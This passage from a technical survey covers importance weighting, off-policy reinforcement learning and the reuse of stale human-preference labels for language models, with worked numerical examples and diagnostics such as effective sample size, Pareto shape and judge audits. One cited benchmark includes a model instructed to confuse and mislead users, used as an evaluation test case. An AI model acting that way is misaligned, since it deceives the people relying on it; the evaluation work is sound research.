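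Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. Repeated updates make such a response less and less likely, until the current policy gives one of its tokens less than a ten-thousandth of the probability the old policy gave it. Removing from training only the tokens whose probability had fallen this far didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after the first of these did.

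This happens because each token is weighted by its own ratio. Suppose token 30 has a ratio of 0.0001 and token 31 has a ratio of 0.9. The current policy would almost never produce the first 30 tokens, and a weight that included them would be at most about 0.0001. But the per-token weight is 0.9, so training keeps lowering the probability of words that follow an opening the model now almost never produces. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *BAPO* that samples with negative advantages dominate the updates in off-policy training.

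Tian and colleagues' method, μ-GRPO, keeps the wide clip range but drops an entire negative-advantage response if any of its tokens falls below the threshold. It had higher average accuracy on five math benchmarks than standard GRPO for four of five models, for example 68.6% against 66.1% on a 7B model from DeepSeek. On Qwen 3 8B its accuracy was lower (48.2% against 50.3%), but training took 26 hours instead of 58. On average, training was 1.53 times as fast.

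Accuracy fell when the sampler produced fewer batches. With 4,096 total updates on Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, it was 48.0% with four batches, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one.

It may be possible to do without the ratio. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) replaces it with a gate based on the likelihood of the whole response. On Countdown with 16 updates per batch, the final reward was 0.76 with the gate alone, 0.70 with the gate and clipped ratios, and 0.66 with GRPO. According to the paper, the gate would probably fail at sufficiently large delays. As with WPO for preference pairs, it is unclear whether the benefit comes from correcting the distribution or from ignoring text that the current model would be very unlikely to write.

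### Differences caused by the trainer's settings

Comparisons between these methods are easy to get wrong. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) describes a new method, SAN, that uses no probabilities from the sampler and at first appeared to beat importance weighting. With the sampler refreshed every 64 updates, all nine runs of SAN and its variants finished above all six baseline runs. Pan then checked the launch scripts and logs line by line and found several mistakes in the setup.

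| Mistake | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| The clipped ratio used the trainer's recomputed probabilities, so the clip never acted | 10% to 28% accuracy with a refresh every 96 updates | 76% to 79% with capped weights based on the sampler's probabilities |
| A script dropped the random seed from the importance-weighted runs only | SAN and its variants ahead in every run | Average lead of 0.9 points |
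| The queue of stored responses reused its first batch for 33 updates | Importance weighting ended with a reward of 0.00 | 0.70 |

The formulas for two SAN variants also differed from their written description, so comparing them mixed two changes.

After the mistakes were corrected, SAN and importance weighting performed about equally well in the main training software. In a smaller trainer with different settings, SAN still led by 7 to 10 points. The mistakes had been hard to see in the normal logs. In the runs where clipping never took effect, the sampler and trainer drifted 7 to 9 nats apart per token, while the logged share of clipped tokens was exactly 0%.

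Pan used one small model and runs of mostly 100 updates, so his results don't show that other published rankings are wrong. He also notes that the earlier stale-data studies he checked do take their ratios against the sampler. But when a baseline collapses completely, there is reason to suspect that its ratio has the wrong denominator.

### What carries over to human preference data

The weights are calculated the same way for stored human comparisons, and further reducing the probability of responses the model now rarely produces is probably risky there too. A rejected answer in an old preference pair plays much the same role as a response with a negative advantage. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation of WPO, most of the benefit came from reducing the influence of unlikely rejected answers. However, none of the experiments on stale samples tested this with human labels.

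The delays of 256 or 1,024 updates don't carry over to human labels collected before training, because an update doesn't move the policy a fixed distance. Li and colleagues found that movement depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The policy that supplied the samples also kept improving in these experiments. At update 2,000, M2PO with a delay of 256 trains on responses from the policy at update 1,744, whereas labels collected before training would still be for responses from the policy at update 0. The closest parallel is the μ-GRPO run with a single batch, which did worst of the settings tried, even though a checker scored every answer.

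Exact checking also makes stale samples easy to replace. When the effective sample size (ESS) falls too low, the trainer copies its weights to the sampler, and the checker immediately scores the new responses. A developer who depends on human judgments would have to pay raters and wait for them.

With a reward model, the developer can generate and score new samples without collecting more human feedback, but the labels the reward model was trained on do not get any newer. Handling stale samples perfectly would only make training behave as if every response were fresh. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's overoptimisation experiments, the policies trained on their own recent responses, and their gold scores still fell.

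## Changes that model probabilities do not reveal

A developer can know both models' probabilities exactly, have ample coverage, and still get the wrong answer from old labels. This happens if people now ask different things or judge answers differently, or if the old labels aren't a fair sample of people's judgments.

### Raters' standards

In the three-response example, the new model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the weighted old labels correctly put its approval at 0.71. Suppose people have since grown tired of answers like C, whose approval rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. The new model's true average is now 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.56, but the weighted estimate is still 0.71. For a given prompt, the error is

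Σ π_new(y | x) · ( g_then(x, y) − g_now(x, y) )

so it is largest when standards have changed for the responses that the new model favours. The old model's approval has fallen only from 0.51 to 0.48, because it rarely gives C.

In principle, a weight can correct for this too. Each old approval of C would count for 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and each old rejection for 0.4/0.1, or 4. But the developer can compute these ratios only if they already know how people rate C today, and then they no longer need the old labels on C.

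A general change in strictness is easier to handle if raters compare responses instead of scoring them, because it doesn't affect which response they prefer. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which trains agents rather than language models, converts scores that people give in real time into comparisons. It compares only within windows of ten consecutive scores, about five seconds, during which the rater's scale should be stable. Comparisons don't help if raters come to prefer a different response.

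In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's choices change. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session. Among 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same comparison changed 6% to 20% of the time, and more often for difficult comparisons. For the least consistent participants, a model fitted to one session's answers usually became less accurate as they answered more questions.

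Some of this is noise and some may be real change, but the choices alone aren't enough to tell them apart. For example, many participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that favouring recent labels makes sense in the first case but not the second. Judgments about kidneys over two weeks are also weak evidence of how opinions of chatbot answers change over a year.

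### Giving older labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO for preferences that change over time, called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step at which the rater gave the label, T is the present, and γ is between 0 and 1. The method needs a date for every label but no model probabilities beyond those in the DPO loss.

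Suppose the labels arrived in 100 equal batches and γ is 0.95. The newest 20 batches then carry 65% of the total weight. If raters reversed all their preferences just before those batches, ordinary DPO would learn the outdated preferences, which make up 80% of the labels, while NS-DPO would lean towards the current ones. However, the weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which by the usual formula falls from 100 batches to about 39.

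Son and colleagues prove a bound on *regret*, the gap in average reward between the best policy for current preferences and the trained one. They assume a simple policy with d adjustable parameters, responses that cover every relevant direction, and some labels from every time step. The best policy's parameters may change suddenly or gradually, as long as the total distance they move is at most a known amount B. With n labels, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is then at most

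d · √B / n^(1/4)

if the developer sets γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)). For a fixed B, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are stable. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows along with n and the bound doesn't shrink at all.

Their experiments with Llama 2 7B simulated the drift in three ways:

- **Survey opinions** moved gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO ordered more than 60% of held-out pairs correctly by the final preferences, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
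- **UltraFeedback pairs** got their labels from one reward model before a certain date and from another after it. NS-DPO's lead reached as much as 20 points when the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs. It disappeared when they disagreed on 70% or fewer.
- **Safety-related pairs** had labels that first favoured helpfulness and later safety. With a gradual change, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points.

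NS-DPO also matched DPO when there was no drift, so discounting did little harm in that test. But in some of the experiments on safety-related pairs, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The changes were also much more drastic than those Keswani and colleagues saw in real people. And accuracy at ordering pairs doesn't show whether the policy writes better answers.

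Discounting can only shift weight from older labels to newer ones. If the developer bought every label in one batch before training, the labels all have the same age and discounting changes nothing. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related limit for policies that never use feedback on their actions. If a user's preferences switch at an unknown moment and nothing in the prompt indicates the switch, such a policy makes errors in proportion to the time it runs. A policy that updates after its first error following each switch makes errors in proportion to the number of switches.

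A developer without recent labels can try to prepare for a change instead of correcting for it. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to do well under the worst preference distribution within some distance of the training data. The developer has to decide how large a change to guard against.

### Prompts and users

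A change in prompts is easier to correct, because the developer can see the new prompts without asking anyone to judge an answer. Suppose 80% of the labelled prompts asked for summaries and 20% for code, but users now ask for summaries 40% of the time and code 60%. If people approve of 80% of the new model's summaries and 50% of its code, its average approval rate is now 62%. Weights based only on the model's probabilities give 74%, the average for the old mixture. To correct this, the developer can also multiply each summary's weight by 0.4/0.8 and each coding answer's weight by 0.6/0.2. This second set of weights alone halves the effective sample size, on top of any loss from the response weights.

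The correction works only if the labelled prompts include every kind that users now send, and if people within each category ask and judge much as before. If beginners have replaced experts, they may type the same question but want a different answer. This changes g rather than P(x), so weighting the prompts doesn't correct it.

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, present a method called IW-DPO that doesn't require the developer to know what has changed. It weights each pair's DPO loss by

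w = P_deployment(x, a, b, verdict) / P_training(x, a, b, verdict)

which covers prompts, responses and verdicts together. To estimate this ratio, the developer needs a small set of labelled pairs from the deployed product. The old data must also contain pairs of every kind found there.

Estimating the probability of whole texts would be very hard, so IW-DPO first reduces each pair to one or two numbers. One version uses the pair's current DPO loss, and the other uses the policy's implicit scores for the two responses. If low-loss pairs make up half of the deployment sample but only a quarter of the training data, each low-loss training pair gets a weight of about 2. IW-DPO re-estimates the weights as the policy trains, and Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* that such repeated estimation adds substantial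 computation. Reducing pairs to so few numbers also limits what the weights can correct. In the version that uses the loss, two pairs with the same loss get the same weight even if only one of them resembles deployment.

Lodkaew and colleagues tested three cases in which the training data mixed relevant pairs with irrelevant ones:

| Training data | Deployment |
|---|---|
| Helpful answers, some of them harmful | Helpful and harmless answers |
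| Science and science-fiction prompts | Science prompts |
| Labels reflecting American and Indian culture | Labels reflecting Indian culture |

IW-DPO's win rate was about 4% better than DPO's overall. The gain was smaller in the cultural case, where the verdicts changed, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. In every case the old data already contained suitable pairs, so the method only had to find them. If a developer's raters have all changed their minds, the old data contains no such pairs.

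### Conversations

In a conversation, the prompt for the third reply includes the model's first two replies and the user's responses to them. A new model would have replied differently and received different responses, so its later prompts would come from a different distribution, even with the same users and opening questions.

Suppose model 1 asks a clarifying question in 20% of conversations and model 2 in 80%. People approve of the final answer 90% of the time after a clarifying question and 50% of the time otherwise. If both models write the same final answers given the same history, a weight based on the final answer alone is always 1. The estimate for model 2 is then 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.58, but its true approval rate is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.82.

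The correct weight multiplies the ratios for every reply up to the rating:

w = Π π_new(yₜ | hₜ) / π_old(yₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the whole conversation before reply yₜ. Conversations with a clarifying question then get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the others 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which gives 0.82. The user's messages cancel from the ratio as long as users would respond in the same way to the same history.

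This requires complete transcripts and both models' probabilities but no new labels. However, it makes the weights much more extreme. In the earlier example, the ESS share falls from 13.5% for a single 200-token reply to about 0.005% for five such replies.

An automatic judge doesn't avoid the problem either. The developer can run the new model on stored conversations, but the user messages in them were written in response to the old model. To learn how those conversations would have gone with the new model, the developer needs real users or a convincing simulation of them.

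### When users choose the model

Many products let users pick a model, so the people who rate one model may differ from those who rate another. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and beginners approve of 80% of either model's answers while experts approve of 40%. If beginners make up three quarters of model A's users and one quarter of model B's, the logs will show approval rates of 70% for A and 50% for B. Statisticians call such logs *confounded*, because a trait of the user affects both the choice of model and the rating. If the product records who is an expert, the developer can compare the models within each group. If it doesn't, collecting more logs makes the estimated difference more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

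*The Partial Testimony of Logs* combines three sources to get around this: the large confounded log, a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and a replay system that runs any candidate model on stored prompts. The experiment gives r*(x, m), the average rating of response m to prompt x. Random assignment means that the people who rate a response are no longer those who sought out the model that wrote it. Replay shows which responses each model gives. The value of model a on prompt x is then

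q(x, a) = average of r*(x, m), with m drawn from model a

and averaging over prompts gives the model's overall value. The log doesn't appear in this formula. The theorem shows that the experiment and the replay are enough, and the log only helps to estimate r* more precisely.

The theorem holds only if the replayed responses match what users would have seen, people rate by the same standard in the log and the experiment, and the experiment's prompts represent those of interest. It also requires that a user's unrecorded traits have no effect on the response except through the prompt. This last condition generally fails in longer conversations, where users shape what the model sees. The theorem covers only models included in the experiment. The same reasoning could extend to a newer model only if people in the experiment had rated the kinds of responses it gives.

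The paper tests six ways of estimating r*, including one that pools the log with the experiment and sets the log's weight by cross-validation on the experiment. In the summarisation test, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles, an AI judge scored the summaries, and the researchers simulated four types of user. The table shows regret, which here is the average score lost by choosing the system with the highest estimate for an article instead of the best one.

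| Log records | Randomised ratings | Log only | Experiment only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

With 200 randomised ratings, using the experiment alone worked slightly better than any method that used the log, but with only 20, the log clearly helped. Across all 48 settings, pooling had the best average rank and using only the log came second. Self-selection therefore seems to have done little harm in this benchmark, and the results don't show how well pooling would work with a badly confounded log.

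A doubly robust correction from the experiment reduced the error in the log-only estimates of each system's overall value from 0.048 to 0.039, but raised the error in the experiment-only estimates from 0.084 to 0.161. The correction is very noisy because 100 randomised ratings across 20 systems leave about five per system.

### When users choose whether to rate

Most users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied with a response. If 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer gets 30 positive ratings and 80 negative ones, so the measured approval rate is 27% instead of 60%. Importance weights carry this error over to the new model.

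Dividing the number of ratings from each group by that group's chance of leaving one corrects the error: 30/0.05 = 600 satisfied users and 80/0.2 = 400 dissatisfied users. But the developer doesn't know those chances, and sees only 110 ratings and 890 users who left none. The same numbers would appear if 300 users were satisfied and 10% of them left a rating, along with about 11% of the 700 dissatisfied users. The developer therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the approval rate is 60% or 30%.

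*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulates this problem with 10,232 UltraFeedback responses, treating GPT-4's scores as the users' true opinions. In the simulation, dissatisfied users in some topics were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating.

| Method | Estimated share of satisfied users |
|---|---|
| True value | 62% |
| Average of the ratings | 26% |
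| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 38% |
| Statistical model with assumptions about who leaves ratings | 55% |

The last method assumes that around 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with some leeway around both figures. Its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72% and contained the true value in all 50 repetitions. Similar models without these assumptions missed the true value by 22 to 33 percentage points.

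The assumptions fit the simulation, in which satisfied users' average response rate was also 7%. When satisfaction had no effect on who left a rating, the method was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get the necessary figures from any feedback channel. An operator can count positive ratings, but can't tell what share of satisfied users left them without knowing how many users were satisfied.

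We therefore need another source of information about the silent users, such as a follow-up survey of a random sample. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) suggests having AI evaluate chat transcripts, which exist even when the customer left no rating. Its method allows for bias in those evaluations.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, corrected for a changed policy and missing ratings together. Seven students used a health coach built on a language model and rated 280 of its 350 replies. The researchers wanted to know how satisfied users would be if the coach used its tools (web search, code and email) more or less often. For each reply, their doubly robust estimate adds up

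q̂(x, π) + (m / p̂) · w · ( r − q̂(x, a) )

and then averages over replies. Here q̂ is the predicted rating, a is what the coach did, m is 1 if the user left a rating r and 0 if not, and p̂ is the estimated chance of a rating. A rated reply with p̂ = 0.5 therefore counts double, standing in for a similar one that nobody rated. This works if the recorded features explain who leaves ratings, but not if satisfaction itself still affects the decision. Given one rated and one unrated reply, the model behind p̂ would give the rated one the higher chance about 71% of the time, so the missing ratings weren't purely random. That figure doesn't show whether satisfaction played a part.

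The weights w cover only which tool the coach used and whether its answer was concise or detailed, not the answer's text. With so few options, at most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap of 50. This method is practical for evaluating a change in these decisions while the language model stays the same, but it can't evaluate a retrained model that writes different text.

Always using a tool had the highest estimated overall score, which combined satisfaction with measures such as whether the tools worked. But among users with low health literacy and high confidence, it lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using one. Seven people divided into four groups are too few to establish this effect, but the result is a reason to look at subgroups. Ozolcer and Bae also evaluated each reply separately, given the conversation so far, and don't claim to estimate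 a policy's long-term effect. A coach that always used tools would have had different conversations by the tenth reply, and their weights don't account for that.

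## Measurements that show old data has stopped being reliable

A developer with a file of old labels rarely knows which of these problems affects it. Several measurements can help, and most take little effort because they need only model probabilities or unlabelled responses. But those measurements can't detect a change in raters' standards or a drop in a judge's accuracy, so the developer also needs some fresh labels.

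### The average weight

Raw importance weights should average 1 over the old model's responses. The developer computes

w̄ = (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n

before any clipping, flattening or self-normalising, and compares its distance from 1 with its standard error, sd(w)/√n. In the three-response example the weights have a standard deviation of 1.37, so with 1,000 labels the average should usually lie between 0.91 and 1.09.

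An average weight far above 1 suggests that the probabilities are wrong, as in the temperature example, where it was about 2,000. An average far below 1 suggests that the labelled sample lacks responses that the new model often gives. The average is a sensitive check for these missing responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis use it as the worst case in their proof that a sample can be too small.

Self-normalising the weights forces their average to 1, so a developer can no longer use the average to detect unreliable data. In the earlier case of 800-token responses with s² = 32, about 21% of the new model's responses have a weight below 94,000. If a developer estimates that share from 1,000 old responses, the second theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that the self-normalised estimate will be exactly 100% in at least 98.9% of such samples, because the old model almost never writes a response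 with a weight of 94,000 or more.

An average near 1 is weaker evidence because it also occurs if the developer mistakenly compares the old model with itself, or if the sample lacks a response that makes up only 2% of the new model's output.

### Concentration in a few labels

Effective sample size (ESS) doesn't account for responses missing from the sample, and there is no agreed minimum for it. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 30% of the sample, which by the usual formula keeps the variance within about 3.3 times that of an unweighted average. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, rejected importance sampling for a study of stroke treatment because the ESS was 0.21% of the sample, "48× below threshold", which implies a minimum of about 10%.

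The largest weight's share of the total, max(w)/Σw, shows how much the estimate depends on a single label. The ESS always lies between 1/share and 1/share², so if one label has 10% of the weight, the ESS is between 10 and 100, however many labels there are.

Some studies instead report how many weights reached a cap, which is less informative. Ozolcer and Bae report that at most 0.29% of weights reached their cap of 50, or about one reply in 350. If one of 350 replies had a weight of 50 and the rest had a weight of 1, that reply would carry 12.5% of the total weight and the effective sample size (ESS) would be only 56.

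### The Pareto shape of the largest weights

Another check looks at how quickly the largest weights thin out. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the M largest of n raw weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n. With 1,000 labels, M is 95. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these weights, in which the chance that a weight above the threshold u exceeds it by more than z is

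(1 + k · z/σ)^(−1/k)

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape k determines how heavy the tail is. Far out in the tail, doubling a threshold divides the chance that a weight exceeds it by 2^(1/k), which is 4 when k = 0.5 and 2 when k = 1. The weights have a finite variance only if k is below 0.5, and a finite average only if k is below 1.

Vehtari and colleagues found importance sampling very stable when the estimated k was below 1/3. When k was between 0.5 and 0.7, the method still gave useful results after they replaced the M largest weights with values from the fitted curve. This smoothing causes less bias than capping all the large weights at one value. When k was above 0.7, the estimates converged too slowly to be practical and their reported errors were unreliable, so the software gives a warning.

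For text, k is best read as a description of the sample. True importance weights always average 1, so an estimate above 1 can't be the true k. If ln w is normally distributed, every moment of the weights is finite and the true k is 0. But with s² = 8 and 1,000 labels, the top 95 weights typically give an estimate of about 1. This high estimate correctly warns that the old data is unreliable, since the ESS share is then 0.03%.

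The fit extrapolates from the weights in the sample, so it can't detect when the sample lacks a kind of response altogether. It also doesn't use the ratings, so Vehtari and colleagues recommend a second fit to the products of weight and rating, w · r, or to w · √(1 + r²) if ratings can be zero.

### KL divergence

The developer can estimate the KL divergence of the new model from the old by sampling responses from the new model and averaging ln w over them. This requires no labels, and the average of ln w is much more stable than the average of w. The responses must come from the new model, because divergence measured on the old model's text can stay flat while the new model collapses, as it did in the Countdown experiments.

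Although exp(KL) is a rough guide to the number of labels needed, the result is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail threshold. For a bell curve with s² = 2, where the divergence is 1 nat, the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis requires about 80,000 labels to guarantee that the expected error in the average weight is at most 0.1. A direct calculation from the variance shows that 640 are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find error bounds useful to practitioners.

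The condition from Beh and colleagues is easier to apply. If more than a very small share of the new model's own responses have weights above the number of labels, n, the old data can't represent those responses.

KL divergence also doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Suppose the new model starts every answer with "Certainly!", the old model did so 1% of the time, and the two are otherwise the same. The divergence is 4.6 nats and the ESS share is 1%, even though raters may not care about the word.

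### A classifier that tells old responses from new

If the probabilities are unavailable, the developer can train a classifier on equal numbers of old and new responses and test it on responses to other prompts. If the models write alike, it can only guess, and its accuracy will be about 50%. The best possible accuracy for a given prompt is

½ + ¼ · Σ |π_new(y | x) − π_old(y | x)|

which is 70% in the three-response example. With 400 test responses, guessing has a standard error of 2.5 points, so an accuracy above 55% is unlikely to be luck. The same test works on prompts alone, where it shows whether users are asking different things.

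High accuracy shows that the models differ but not by how much, because accuracy levels off near 100%. In the bell-curve case, the best possible accuracy is 76% when the ESS share is 13.5% and 92% when the share is 0.03%. Accuracy rises only to 99.8% when the share falls to about 10⁻¹⁴.

The classifier also detects harmless differences. Its accuracy would be 99.5% for the "Certainly!" model, but it may also miss a wrong sign in a calculation, which matters a great deal. The old labels can help distinguish harmless differences from ones that matter. The developer uses the classifier to sort the labelled responses by how closely they resemble the new model's, then checks whether the judge's error changes with resemblance. If the judge is accurate on the least similar responses but scores the most similar ones too highly, its error is probably even larger on the new model's own responses.

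### Target-typicality coverage

Landesberg and Narayan propose a measure called *target-typicality coverage* (TTC), which estimates how many of the old responses would be typical of the new model. It uses the new model's average surprise per token,

−(1/T) · ln π_new(y | x)

where T is the number of tokens in the response. The developer computes this for a sample of the new model's own responses and finds the value that 90% of them stay below. TTC is the share of the old responses that also stay below it. For two identical models it should be 90%. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on old data if it is under 70%.

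A low TTC is a clear warning, because most of the old responses are then unlikely under the new model. But a high TTC can be misleading. Suppose the old model always gives one standard answer, while the new model gives it 20% of the time and spreads the rest over 80 other answers of equal length, at 1% each. TTC is 100% because the standard answer is the new model's most typical answer, but the old labels cover only a fifth of what the new model writes.

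### High ESS and near-random rankings

Landesberg and Narayan tested many of these measurements together. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, calibrates a cheap judge on a small set of labels and then checks whether the calibration still holds for each new model. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies:

- Llama 3.3 70B, the old model
- a clone of it, with the same instructions and a different random seed
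- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- the 70B model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5 replaced human raters and scored every response, so the true averages were known. Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 estimators in 16,250 runs, varying the number of prompts and the share with labels. The table shows how often the main estimators ranked two policies correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It also shows their typical error on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding the misleading policy.

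| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, self-normalised | 38% | 0.160 |
| Stabilised weights | 47% | 0.025 |
| Judge's raw scores | 91% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated judge | 92% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated judge, adjusted for length | 94% | 0.026 |

The judge's raw scores already ranked the policies well, so calibration mainly improved the estimated levels. It was also essential for accurate confidence intervals, since the 95% intervals from raw scores never contained the true value. With a calibrated judge, intervals that ignored the uncertainty in the calibration contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. This rose to about 95% when Landesberg and Narayan recalibrated the judge in every bootstrap sample (a random redraw of the data) and added its average error on labelled responses.

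The weights were unreliable even for the clone, which is the same model as the old one. All its weights should have been 1 and its ESS share 100%, but the share was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect differences in how the hosting service splits text into tokens and computes probabilities. If a response has 200 tokens and the errors are independent, a typical error of only 8% per token is enough to reduce the ESS share to 26%. For the other three policies, the raw ESS share was under 1%.

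Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights. Their procedure sorts the old responses by judge score and replaces the weights with smoothed ones that only rise or only fall with the score. It mixes the rising and falling versions, optionally with equal weights, to minimise variance, and rescales the result to average 1. This raised the ESS share to between 82% and 95% for the three policies that really differed, and to 99% for the clone, but the rankings were no better than guessing.

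As with length-normalised weights, the ESS is high here mainly because the procedure evens out the weights. By default, its last step limits the variance of the weights to 1, so the ESS share can't fall below 50%, however different the models are. Clipping with a low cap has a similar effect. For the clone, stabilising also hid the low ESS that had revealed errors in the probabilities.

Nearly equal weights also explain the poor rankings. When the weights average 1, the estimate differs from the old model's average rating by the covariance between weights and ratings, which is at most sd(w) · sd(r). An ESS share of 95% means sd(w) is only 0.22, so if the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the weights can move the estimate by at most 0.044. Every policy therefore gets roughly the old model's score. That score happens to be nearly right for the three well-behaved policies, which fits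 the small typical error in the table. But it is no use for ranking the policies or identifying the misleading one.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan instead attribute the failure to a lack of coverage. They start with a set of responses typical of the new model. α is the share of the new model's responses that fall in this set, β is the share of the old model's responses that do, and σ² is the smallest variance in ratings for any single response in the set.

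1. Weighting the old responses in the set must raise their share from β to α, so their average weight is α/β.
2. The average of a square is at least the square of the average. The average of w² over these responses is therefore at least (α/β)².
3. These responses make up a share β of the old data, so they contribute at least β · (α/β)² = α²/β to the overall average of w².
4. A weight of w multiplies the variance of a rating by w². The variance of one weighted label is then at least σ² · α²/β.

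With n labels, this gives

standard error ≥ σ · α / √(β · n)

Suppose the set contains 90% of the new model's responses and 1% of the old model's, and σ is 0.4. The standard error is then at least 0.051 with 5,000 old labels, whereas rating noise of that size would contribute only 0.006 with 5,000 labels on the new model's own responses.

The bound is higher if the weights vary within the set. The full version multiplies it by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the variance of those weights divided by the square of their mean. The next table gives the multiplier that Landesberg and Narayan report for each policy and the part that comes from coverage alone, α/√β with α = 0.9.

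| Policy | Raw ESS share | TTC | Reported multiplier | Part due to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Misleading | 0.4% | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 |

Coverage, as measured by TTC, explains very little of the multipliers. The larger Llama model has the lowest TTC, but its multiplier is less than half that of the model with a different system prompt. Most of each multiplier comes from uneven weights among typical responses, which the raw ESS had already shown. The proof also assumes exact weights. It explains why raw weights are so noisy, but it doesn't explain the error in stabilised weights, which have little noise but are biased.

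Landesberg and Narayan say that they set the 0.70 limit for about 5,000 prompts and a smallest detectable difference of 0.02 between policies, but they don't show the calculation. The bound gives 0.70 if the weights are equal within the typical set and σ is about 0.33. The weights aren't equal in their data, and a σ of 0.33 would mean that GPT-5's scores for the same response typically varied by a third of the scale. They never scored a response twice to check this. With σ = 0.1, the limit would be about 0.06. The benchmark doesn't show which limit is right, because any limit between 0.50 and 0.79 would have accepted the clone and rejected the rest.

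Even so, coverage gets worse as responses get longer. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and exact weights, TTC fell from over 80% for 25-token responses to under 1% for 400-token ones when the new policy differed moderately or strongly from the old one. The error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the direct method's error stayed near 0.01. The rating in this simulation depended only on the first token, so later tokens only added variation to the weights.

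### The judge's average error on fresh labels

The three-response example meets every limit that Landesberg and Narayan set for weights and overlap, with an ESS share of 35% and a TTC of 100%. They also compare the judge's scores for the two models using the *Bhattacharyya affinity*, which adds up √(old share · new share) over the possible scores and should be at least 0.85. In the example it is 0.91. The weights give the right answer here, 0.71, but a developer who relied on the calibrated judge would get 0.62, and none of these measurements would reveal the error.

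A few fresh labels would. The developer takes a random sample of m responses from the new model, has people rate them, and computes

ē = (1/m) · Σ ( rᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ, yᵢ) )

where r is the rating and ĝ the judge's calibrated score. An average error of zero means that the judge gives the right average for this model. The 95% interval is about ē ± 1.96 · sd/√m, with sd the standard deviation of the individual errors.

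Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy for this audit. They used it to find the average error of −0.31 on the misleading policy, while the other three policies passed. They advise against reporting an absolute score for a policy that fails, although a ranking may still be valid. Adding ē to the judge's average corrects that average but not the scores of individual responses.

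An error of 0.31 is easy to detect. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the confidence interval for the average error is ±0.055 with 50 labels and ±0.028 with 200. Detecting an average error of 0.02 80% of the time would take nearly 800 labels. Yes-or-no ratings are noisier, with a standard deviation of around 0.4, and need about four times as many labels. Passing an audit with 50 labels therefore rules out only large errors, so the interval is more useful than the pass-or-fail result.

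As in the three-response example, a calibrated judge can also fail just because the new model gives a different mix of good and bad responses. Landesberg and Narayan demonstrated this with 9,999 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which response A won about half the time. When they calibrated on data where A won 30% of the time, the estimate was 0.14 too low. With 70%, it was 0.14 too high. An older correction uses the judge's error rates separately for wins and losses:

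(share judged wins + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

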